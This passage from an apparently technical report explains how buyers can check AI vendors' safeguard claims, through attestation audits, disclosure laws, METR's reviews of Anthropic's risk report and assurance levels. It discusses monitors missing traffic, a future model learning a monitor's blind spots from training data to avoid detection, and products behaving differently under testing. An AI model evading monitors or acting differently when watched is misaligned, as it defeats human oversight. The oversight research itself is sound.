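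Apple's chain is weakest at the link to the source code. Apple publishes the source of only some security-critical components, and Husain and Nguyen cite research by Dittmar and colleagues, who could not match that source to the shipped programs through reproducible builds. Researchers often have to reverse-engineer the finished programs, which is slow. Under the 90-day allowance, a release could also handle requests for almost three months before any outsider can inspect it.

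Apple designed the original servers as well as the software. The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation offers users limited guarantees when Apple in effect owns the attestation keys. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components there that could leak user data if compromised need attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. This requirement partly answers the objection, although Apple still approves all the software. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026).

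Google's own service required more trust in Google when the security firm NCC Group reviewed it in 2025. An internal Google system checks the servers' attestations, and the user's phone relies on a key that Google's systems let only approved servers use. NCC Group's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that only Google and auditors it admits could verify whether someone had compromised the system. Google had published hashes of its programs but not yet the programs, so outsiders had the bare measurements that Imamura warns about. Google planned to let experts inspect the programs and the attestation evidence in later releases.

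The WhatsApp app checks the attestation itself. Cloudflare, an internet company, maintains the log for Meta, which owns WhatsApp. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says the log covers software images and hashes of the language model's prompts. Logging prompts is useful beyond privacy, because a customer could notice when a vendor edits a system prompt that contains a safety rule. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that independent researchers could verify the system continuously. A year later, full reproducibility of the software images was still a challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

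The purchasing agent's buyer follows the same rule as Apple's devices if it encrypts the bank credential only for an approved gateway. Apple's design also hides users' identities from the systems that choose a server, so an attacker can't steer a particular person to a compromised one. A payment gateway can't easily copy this protection because it has to know whose account it is using. Its vendor could therefore direct one customer to a weaker release, which is another reason for the buyer to approve measurements individually.

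### What independent reviewers found

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's service, including 15 on the public report. They listed 11 findings, of which three were of medium severity, four low and four informational. One medium-severity finding was that someone inside Google might identify a user by comparing when different servers handled requests. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult. It said it was working on the other two medium-severity findings, which could let an attacker overload the system.

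The consultants also found weaknesses in the procedure for checking Google's releases. The instructions didn't include a way to tell whether a signing key was genuine, so a release signed with an attacker's key would have passed. The checking tool repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could have made a fake release look valid on screen. Google said it had since corrected the tool.

Two outside firms reviewed WhatsApp's service in 2025. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and reported 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its review and reported 28 issues. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates eight of them high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

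Two of these issues concerned the attestation check. The app accepted the server's own report of which security patches it had installed, so a compromised server could falsely report that it was up to date. The attestation also contained no timestamp or random number from the app, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta corrected both. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity.

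NCC Group rated none of its findings on Google's service high-severity, but its review excluded the phone apps and the platform based on AMD's TEE technology. Trail of Bits found important flaws in the corresponding parts of WhatsApp's system, so the eight high-severity findings there don't show that WhatsApp's service was less secure than Google's. NCC Group's consultants also depended on Google for some of their evidence. They lacked permission to examine crash records directly, so they watched over a shared screen as Google staff showed that three programs saved no copy of their memory when they crashed.

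### What the measurement can miss

Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's servers loaded settings files after the platform had taken the measurement. One possible setting makes the system load extra code when a program starts, which a malicious insider at Meta could have used to copy messages while the attestation remained valid. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware, so the host could have invented a device with access to protected memory. Meta now filters the settings and verifies the tables at startup. At Google, NCC Group's consultants could not immediately tell whether some programs relied on security-relevant settings that the log didn't track.

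A vendor can hash the settings separately. Imamura describes this method for confidential containers, which are packaged programs that run inside a protected virtual machine. The host supplies a policy file at startup, and the platform includes the file's hash in the attestation. Software covered by the measurement checks the file against the hash before starting the container. The gateway's vendor could do the same with the file that contains the payment rule, and the buyer would then check one hash for the program and another for the rule.

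Model weights are a harder problem, because nobody can read them to find out what a model will do. Imamura suggests that a public, attested server program could hash the weights it loads and add the hash to the evidence. Like Schnabl and colleagues' attested test scores, this would show that the vendor still uses the model an evaluator tested, but not that the model will refuse every forbidden payment.

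Each new release normally has a new measurement, so a buyer who has approved only one value of m must stop payments until someone reviews the change. The buyer could avoid this by accepting every logged release, but would then have to trust the vendor again. The contract could require the vendor to log each release and give the buyer the changed source code a week before using it, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes.

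A perfect match between source code and measurement is of limited use if the code is too large to review. Anderson and colleagues found parts of Google's code complex and hard to navigate, and they reviewed more than 370 connections to other services only lightly. The requirement that a reference monitor be small therefore applies to everything inside the TEE. The gateway's rule might take an afternoon to read, but its enclave also contains a Linux kernel and libraries. The reviewer should state which of these they read and which they took on trust.

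### Public code or a confidential audit

Apple and Google differ on who should inspect the code. Apple wants security researchers in general to be able to confirm that the software in production matches what they examined. Google relied on an outside auditor for its first release and called this a "foundational step" towards deeper independent verification.

With public code, customers don't have to trust an auditor whom the vendor chose and paid. Outsiders can also keep checking after an audit would have ended, because each new release goes into the log. Few customers will check releases themselves, and for that reason two developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed considered reproducibility irrelevant to end users. But one skilled person can rebuild a release and publish the measurement for everyone else.

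Vendors object that publication is expensive and exposes trade secrets. It can also help attackers if the code includes a trained guardrail. And a competent reviewer may not volunteer. A paid auditor will at least examine the code, and can also read internal documents and question the engineers. Before WhatsApp's users relied on the system, Meta had repaired or partly repaired every serious flaw that its auditor, Trail of Bits, reported. Volunteers would probably have found these flaws later, if at all.

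A confidential audit covers only the versions the auditor saw. Anderson and colleagues identify the exact version of one Google library they reviewed, but users could not tell whether Google's servers were still running it. Their report also concludes that Google as an organization could extract user data, and that this is unavoidable because Google builds the hardware. Publishing all the software would not remove that ability either.

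Imamura proposes a way to check secret code without trusting an auditor. The vendor gives its source code to two publicly inspectable programs, each running in a TEE. One builds the code and signs the source hash with the measurement of the build. The other runs automated checks, such as a scan for common security flaws, and signs the source hash with the findings. If the two source hashes agree and the measurement matches that of the running gateway, the buyer knows that the findings apply to the code the gateway was built from.

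The idea is at an early stage, since Imamura's prototype ran only a syntax check and one security scanner on a Python script. A vendor could also run many checks and disclose only the favorable results, so buyers should specify in advance which checks they require. An ordinary security scanner would probably not detect that a payment rule relies on a category the model wrote, because the code would work as its author intended.

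The purchasing agent's vendor should publish the gateway's source code, since a fixed payment limit doesn't depend on secrecy. Confidentiality is easier to justify for fraud-detection rules or a large product with valuable code. In those cases, a human auditor could read the source in private, build the program and sign a statement that includes the program's measurement. Imamura describes an earlier proposal for a public ledger that could record such statements. Customers would still have to trust the auditor's judgment, but they could check that the auditor had reviewed the release they were using.

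## What vendors disclose and what the law requires of their claims

Most AI vendors publish neither their source code nor a log of their releases, so a buyer usually has to start from the vendor's own descriptions of its safeguards. Some of these descriptions are detailed, and several laws punish false statements about safety. But few of the descriptions, and none of the laws discussed here, specifically address which component enforces a limit.

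### Where vendors describe their safeguards

A *system card* accompanies a new model or product and reports how its developer tested it, including how often it refused harmful requests. A *risk report* covers a company's models together and assesses how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Product documentation explains to customers how to set up a product. A vulnerability advisory describes a flaw, the versions it affects and the fix.

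Product documentation and advisories are usually the most useful sources for checking a claim of external enforcement, because system cards mostly report how the model behaves. API7 disclosed in its documentation that some routes skip its guardrails, and Arcjet disclosed that one of its checks fails open. AWS acknowledged a way to run tools without the model in its advisory on CoreBreak. But an advisory appears only after someone has found a flaw, and a vendor can rewrite its documentation, as AWS did for the AgentCore sandbox. A buyer should save a dated copy of any page it relies on.

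Risk reports contain more detail about enforcement than system cards do, but mainly about the developer's own operations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on "blocking interventions", such as sandboxes and classifiers, and "asynchronous monitoring", which examines records after the model has acted. A vendor could truthfully call either one a safeguard, but only a blocking intervention could stop a payment by the purchasing agent.

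The report also disclosed a failure of complete mediation. Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even perfectly accurate classifiers would have missed all of these chats because they never received them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

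### What the AI Agent Index could not find

Most vendors of AI agents disclose far less than this. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for 45 pieces of information, eight of them about safety, on each of 30 widely used agents.

| Information | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 disclose none |
| Tests by third parties | 3 document them, and 23 give no information |
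| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 document one |
| Guardrails of any kind | 9 document none |
| System card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 have one |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure program | 18 have one |

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries, so these companies write about their products but much less about safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Agents for businesses, the group that would include the purchasing agent, had the largest share of missing safety entries, at 66%.

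A missing entry doesn't show that the safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may have a good sandbox that it has never described. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, so some vendors may have published more since. The figures mainly show that public documents will rarely be enough and that buyers have to request documents early in the purchase.

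Vendors' disclosures can also be hard to use. HubSpot says that PacketLabs penetration-tested its Breeze agents but does not disclose the method or results, so a buyer can't tell whether the testers tried anything relevant. Seven of the 13 business agents offer guardrails that customers can set up themselves but have no documented sandbox. A vendor of such a product can truthfully say it "supports" external guardrails even if a particular customer has none switched on.

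### What METR saw in private

An outside reviewer with private access can partly make up for thin public documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not inspect the monitoring software or run their own tests.

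Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they gave a different main reason: the models' limited capabilities, rather than strong safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the security blogger's commentary, Anthropic kept specific monitoring weaknesses out of the public version so that they would not end up in search indexes or future models' training data. This precaution is sensible, but the examples most useful to an attacker are the ones in which the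 monitoring failed, so removing them leaves readers with too favorable a picture.

Private access can also reveal that a public statement is more confident than the analysis behind it. The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. Similarly, a vendor that describes its gateway's error rate as "below 1%" could have measured 0.01% or 0.99%.

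In another review, from May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). The survey was supposed to support the conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but considered the evidence in the report inadequate. A buyer who receives only a vendor's summary of its tests cannot find a mistake of this kind.

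A favorable review is weaker evidence if the vendor could have blocked or cut it than if the reviewer had a guaranteed right to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that there had been a review.

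The terms were different in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know which ones depend on evidence they can't see.

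Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators such as METR "employee-like access". SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, shares a research center with employees of AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses the shared office and its staff's social ties. It has also criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions. However, METR can only recommend repairs, not order them.

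The purchasing agent's buyer should ask similar questions about any outside review the vendor presents. The reviewer should state what access it had, who paid for the review, whether the vendor could block publication, and whether any conclusion depends on evidence readers can't see.

### The FTC's rule against deceptive claims

In the United States, the broadest rule on vendors' claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Evolv allegedly lacked that basis for claims about its weapon scanners.

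This rule can apply to a claim that a safeguard is outside the model. When the purchasing agent's vendor says that separate code enforces the limit, it makes a factual claim, and the claim matters because a buyer may rely on it when connecting the agent to a bank account. The claim would be false if the limit existed only in the system prompt. The rule also covers statements that are literally true but misleading. If the gateway relies on a payee category that the model writes, the vendor can truthfully say that separate code checks every payment, but a reasonable buyer would take that to mean that a misled model can't get around the limit.

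Words such as "robust" and "enterprise-grade" are hard to disprove, and courts often treat them as ordinary sales talk. A company that describes its enforcement layer precisely therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that promises "industry-leading guardrails". Buyers can counter this incentive to be vague by giving no weight to vague claims.

The FTC is examining how AI companies describe their safeguards. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas covering security incidents, safeguarding practices, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). With the marketing materials and internal records, the agency can compare what a company promised with what its engineers knew. The subpoenas don't mean that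 the FTC has found a violation.

The FTC made a similar request in 2023, when it investigated OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency asked for all public statements about the products' capabilities and accuracy, and for any research into how consumers understood them. Asking for consumer research would also be useful for examining claims about enforcement. If a vendor's own survey showed that customers took "guardrails" to mean a fixed limit, the vendor would struggle to argue later that customers knew it meant training.

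States can act too. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

A buyer can't rely on FTC enforcement to get its money back. Private companies cannot sue under the FTC Act, and an FTC investigation may end years after the purchase with an order that only restricts future claims. The buyer's best protection is to have the vendor's exact statement written into the contract, so that the buyer can pursue a breach of contract claim if the statement is false.

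### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, targets companies that develop the most powerful models. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law prohibits a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

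The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) excludes most commercial safeguards. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Theft by an unsupervised model is on the list, but the purchasing agent would have to make more than 83,000 wrongful payments of $12,000 in one incident to exceed $1 billion. The law also applies only to developers of very large models, and the agent's vendor probably builds on someone else's model.

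SB 53 could reach a developer's statement that a separate classifier blocks bioweapon requests on every route, because the statement concerns how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The legislature added this limit while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer might claim that its classifier covers all traffic without knowing that it misses one group of users, as happened with Anthropic's contractors. The case would then probably depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to check.

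The law also requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Developers don't have to say which safeguards sit outside the model, which is what a tester most needs to know. They can meet the disclosure requirement with a system card, and can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. A company that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Assessments of models that a company uses internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

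### The EU's powers over model providers

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies that build products on those models. Model providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give their business customers enough information to use the model properly. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

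These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

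Under the duties for model providers, companies therefore face more direct penalties for false answers to the regulator than for false statements to customers. If the Commission asks a provider whether its bioweapon filter is a separate classifier that runs on all traffic, the provider can be fined for a misleading reply. The same misleading claim in a brochure would not automatically break these rules.

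A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Its safety chapter gives examples of safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse, and outside it, such as filtering inputs and outputs. Companies that sign the chapter describe their safeguards in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and a company can leave out details that would make a safeguard less effective if published. The AI Office could therefore know that a limit depends entirely on training without customers knowing it.

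Most of this does not apply to the purchasing agent's payment limit, because the vendor's gateway is not a general-purpose model. An older EU directive on misleading advertising is more relevant, because it protects businesses as well as consumers and covers false statements about what a product is and what results to expect from it. National courts and authorities enforce the directive, so a buyer's options depend on the country.

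### Permission to look

Outsiders can't test these claims if the vendor or the law forbids it. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor time, often 90 days, to repair it, and then publishes. This worked for CoreBreak. It works less well when the vendor considers the behavior intended, as AWS did with lookups from the AgentCore sandbox. Researchers should therefore set a publication date when they first report the flaw, without waiting for the vendor to agree that it is one.

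The report may also have no suitable recipient. Twelve of the 30 agents in the index had no documented bug bounty or disclosure program. Where a program exists, it may reject a report that a "hard limit" is only a sentence in the system prompt, because the problem is a false claim by the vendor rather than a conventional security flaw.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also may not cover someone who tests whether a model behaves as promised, if that work doesn't count as security research.

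In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a *safe harbor* to people who test their products in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. A company would promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts, since a suspension can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep, because the company must first distinguish researchers from attackers who send much the same requests.

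Registering researchers in advance would solve that problem, but it would also make it easy for a vendor to cheat as Volkswagen did, by applying stricter filters only to testers. A better arrangement would let researchers register with an independent body, which would confirm their identity only if the vendor tried to suspend or sue them.

Contracts can restrict even paying customers. Terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safety measures, and a script that requests a forbidden payment could count as one. Some software licenses also ban customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent, a practice known as a DeWitt clause after a database researcher whose benchmark results displeased Oracle. The purchasing agent's buyer should negotiate these terms before signing:

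- The buyer and its consultants may send forbidden requests to a test account at any time, by script or through the model.
- The vendor will keep the test account on the same version and settings as the buyer's live account.
- The vendor will not suspend either account because of these tests.
- The buyer may share its results with other customers at once and publish them after 90 days.

A vendor can reasonably require testers to stay out of other customers' data and avoid overloading shared systems, but if it forbids all testing, it is asking the buyer to accept its claim without evidence.

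### The argument over secrecy

Vendors often refuse to describe a safeguard because, they say, the description would help attackers. Security engineers have long held that a safeguard should work even when attackers know its design. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this principle to computers in 1975 and called it "open design". They argued that protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard and replace, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Publishing the mechanism also lets users check for themselves that it is adequate.

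A fixed payment limit meets this standard if the rule is correct and covers every route. If a vendor argues that describing such a rule would let attackers get around it, either the limit is weaker than the vendor claims or the vendor hasn't checked it.

The vendors' argument for secrecy is stronger for trained classifiers and monitors, which always miss some cases that an attacker with a private copy could find. Keeping a classifier's weights secret forces the attacker to practice on the real product, where the vendor may notice. This makes an attack harder, though it doesn't make the classifier reliable.

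Anthropic's concern about training data raises a problem that Kerckhoffs did not have to consider. The model that a monitor watches is one of its possible attackers, and the model's training data may include anything published online. If a company publishes its monitor's blind spots, a future model may learn about them during training and use them to avoid detection.

Vendors sometimes withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to speed up their own work. That may be a legitimate business reason, but it doesn't support a claim that publication would weaken a safeguard. When a vendor withholds a document, the buyer should ask whether the vendor is concerned about attackers, competitors or embarrassment.

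A buyer can sort most details by whether the safeguard would still work if an attacker knew them.

| Detail | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which component enforces the limit, and whether it is a fixed rule or a trained model | Everyone | A sound limit doesn't depend on hiding this |
| Fields the rule reads, and who can change them | Everyone | Buyers need this to find inputs that the model controls |
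| Routes without the safeguard | Customers, and everyone once the vendor has closed the gap | Customers can avoid these routes, but attackers can use them |
| Behavior during an outage | Everyone | If an outage opens the limit, the vendor should repair it, not hide it |
| Repaired flaws | Everyone | Customers need to know whether earlier records are reliable |
| Unrepaired flaws | The vendor and auditors, until a fixed date | Attackers could use them immediately |
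| A classifier's weights, thresholds and known blind spots | Auditors | Attackers could use them to prepare in private |
| Passwords, signing keys and bank credentials | Only the component that needs them | These are the secrets on which protection should depend |

Routes without the safeguard are the hardest case for disclosure, because the information can help both customers and attackers. If the batch API skips the gateway, a customer who doesn't know this may send every payment through it, and an attacker who learns of the gap may look for such customers. The vendor should tell affected customers at once and set a date for telling everyone else. If it has no plan to close the gap, it should publish the exception immediately, because the gap is then part of how the product works.

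### A one-page disclosure for the payment agent

The fictional vendor could put the essential facts about its payment limit on one page. The version below assumes that the vendor has built the attested gateway and published the source code. It pairs each statement with a check the buyer can make without relying on the vendor's word or, where no check is possible, a step the buyer can take instead. A named officer should sign the page, and the contract should include it.

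| Subject | Vendor's statement | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The agent cannot pay more than $10,000 in any 30 days to an account that the buyer has not approved | Request $10,000.01, then three payments of $4,000 |
| Version | Gateway 4.2, on all plans, with its measurement in a public log | Compare the log with a fresh attestation |
| Component | A fixed rule in the gateway; no trained model takes part in the decision | Have a consultant read and rebuild the source code |
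| Data | The account number and amount on the payment order, the bank's record of past payments, and the buyer's list of approved accounts | Label an unapproved payee "approved" and request $12,000 |
| Routes | Only the payment service holds a bank credential for the agent | Ask the bank for its list of credentials, and match each payment to a gateway decision |
| Exclusions | Payments that staff make on the bank's website, one supplier with several accounts, and false invoices below the limit | Set separate controls for these |
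| Failure | No payment if the gateway, the approved list or the bank's records are unavailable | Disconnect each in the test account and request $50 |
| Changes | The limit changes only with a new release, after seven days' notice; two of the buyer's finance administrators can edit the approved list | Read the change log and repeat the tests after each release |
| Outside test | September 2026; 15 working days with source code and test accounts; two minor flaws still open | Ask the testing firm to confirm that the report is complete |
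| Withheld details | The weights of a separate fraud classifier, on which this limit does not depend | Switch the classifier off in the test account and repeat the $12,000 request |
| Permission to test | Customers may test without notice and publish after 90 days | Check that the contract grants the same rights |
| Corrections | The vendor will correct this page within five working days of learning that a statement is wrong | Keep every dated version |

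## Grading the evidence and keeping the verdict current

After the tests, the buyer of the purchasing agent may have hundreds of blocked payments, a valid attestation, a penetration test report and one route that nobody has tried. An overall score would hide the untried route, so the buyer should give each statement in the vendor's claim its own verdict. One false statement can let money out even if all the others are true.

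### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A test or inspection would have exposed the statement as false, and the result doesn't depend on the vendor's word |
| Supported | The evidence favors the statement but covers only part of it or relies on the vendor |
| Untested | Nobody has evidence that would look different if the statement were false |
| Contradicted | At least one repeatable result shows that the statement is false |

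Even if a well-trained model refuses hundreds of times, the claim "a fixed rule blocks the payment" is still untested, because the results would look much the same without the rule. One forbidden payment in the bank's ledger contradicts the claim "the agent cannot pay", however many earlier attempts failed. If the vendor then fixes the fault, the verdict becomes "untested" until someone repeats the test.

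"Confirmed" applies only to the version, settings and routes the tester examined. The claim that no other route exists can be at most "supported", because nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete.

Vendors sometimes refuse a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. For an individual statement, the grade "untested, because the vendor refused" is more accurate than "contradicted", but the buyer should plan as if the statement were false.

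### Common Criteria

The international standard Common Criteria (2022) grades security evaluations of IT products on seven evaluation assurance levels, which the newer edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps. Each higher level requires more evidence from the developer and more checks by the evaluators.

| Level | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests, and a search for publicly known flaws | None specified |
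| EAL2 | Design information, and the developer's test results, some of which evaluators repeat | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | A more detailed design, and the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A design description in a restricted, precise notation, and well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
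| EAL7 | A mathematical presentation of the high-level design, and independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

Evaluators can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function, which could include a small payment gateway.

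The evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly evaluators checked a product, not how much the product protects. The vendor supplies a document called the security target, which defines what the evaluators examine. A gateway could reach EAL7 under a security target that never mentions the 30-day total, so a buyer should read the security target before the certificate.

A certificate for one component is also weak evidence about the whole product. Common Criteria warns that building on a certified component gives no formal assurance about how the parts interact. Its separate packages for combined products cover only attackers up to the enhanced-basic level. The purchasing agent's limit depends on how the gateway, the payment service and the bank work together, so even a certified gateway would need the route and outage tests.

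### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose corresponding author works for the auditing organization AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Auditors' access | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with an API and some internal information; can switch safety classifiers on and off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
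| AAL-2, moderate | Months with logs, incident records, staff and part of the system's interior; can remove every safeguard | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years with full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about |

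The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 as infeasible.

These audits cover a whole company, so they would be a poor way to check one payment limit. Stronger evidence for a narrow claim can also cost much less. The attested payment gateway uses hardware attestation, which the paper reserves for AAL-4, on a single rented server. That doesn't make the product "AAL-4", because the attestation covers only the gateway, not the rest of the vendor's business.

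The scheme's last column is the most useful part for a buyer. Auditors at the two lower levels largely assume that the company isn't deceiving them, so they could miss a product that behaves differently during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did. An assessor of the purchasing agent should likewise list the kinds of deception the tests could not have detected.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the AAL scheme, AAL-2 auditors verify most or all of a company's safety case, and AAL-3 auditors verify every important part.

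For the purchasing agent, the main claim would be that no unapproved account can receive more than $10,000 in 30 days. It rests on four smaller claims:

1. Every payment passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway's rule is correct.
3. The rule reads facts that the model cannot falsify.
4. No payment leaves while the gateway is down.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the bank's list of credentials is evidence about the first, and a false "approved" label tests the third. The main claim is true only if all four are, so small doubts add up. If the buyer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts are related, it could be between 80% and 95%.

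The structure helps a buyer see where more testing would be most useful. But the vendor usually writes the argument, which can be convincing about every route it lists and still omit one. A reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as check the evidence for those listed.

### Flaws in certified products

Even the strictest evaluations miss flaws. Infineon makes security chips that store secret keys, including those in YubiKey 5 login devices. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that one calculation in Infineon's software took slightly more or less time depending on secret values. An attacker who measured a chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes could later work out the key and clone the device. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations.

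Roche, whose company tests such chips, believes nobody had shown that this type of attack works on the algorithm involved. Evaluators may therefore not have looked for it. If every laboratory looks for the same known attacks, 80 evaluations of the same code provide much less evidence than 80 independent checks.

Some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency apparently had the flaw too. They needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The old certificates still had some value, because the attack required physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche considered it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

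### Assessors paid by the assessed

Vendors often present a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates this work, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats these accusations as unproven. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company boards more broadly about "audit mills" that sell cheap SOC reports.

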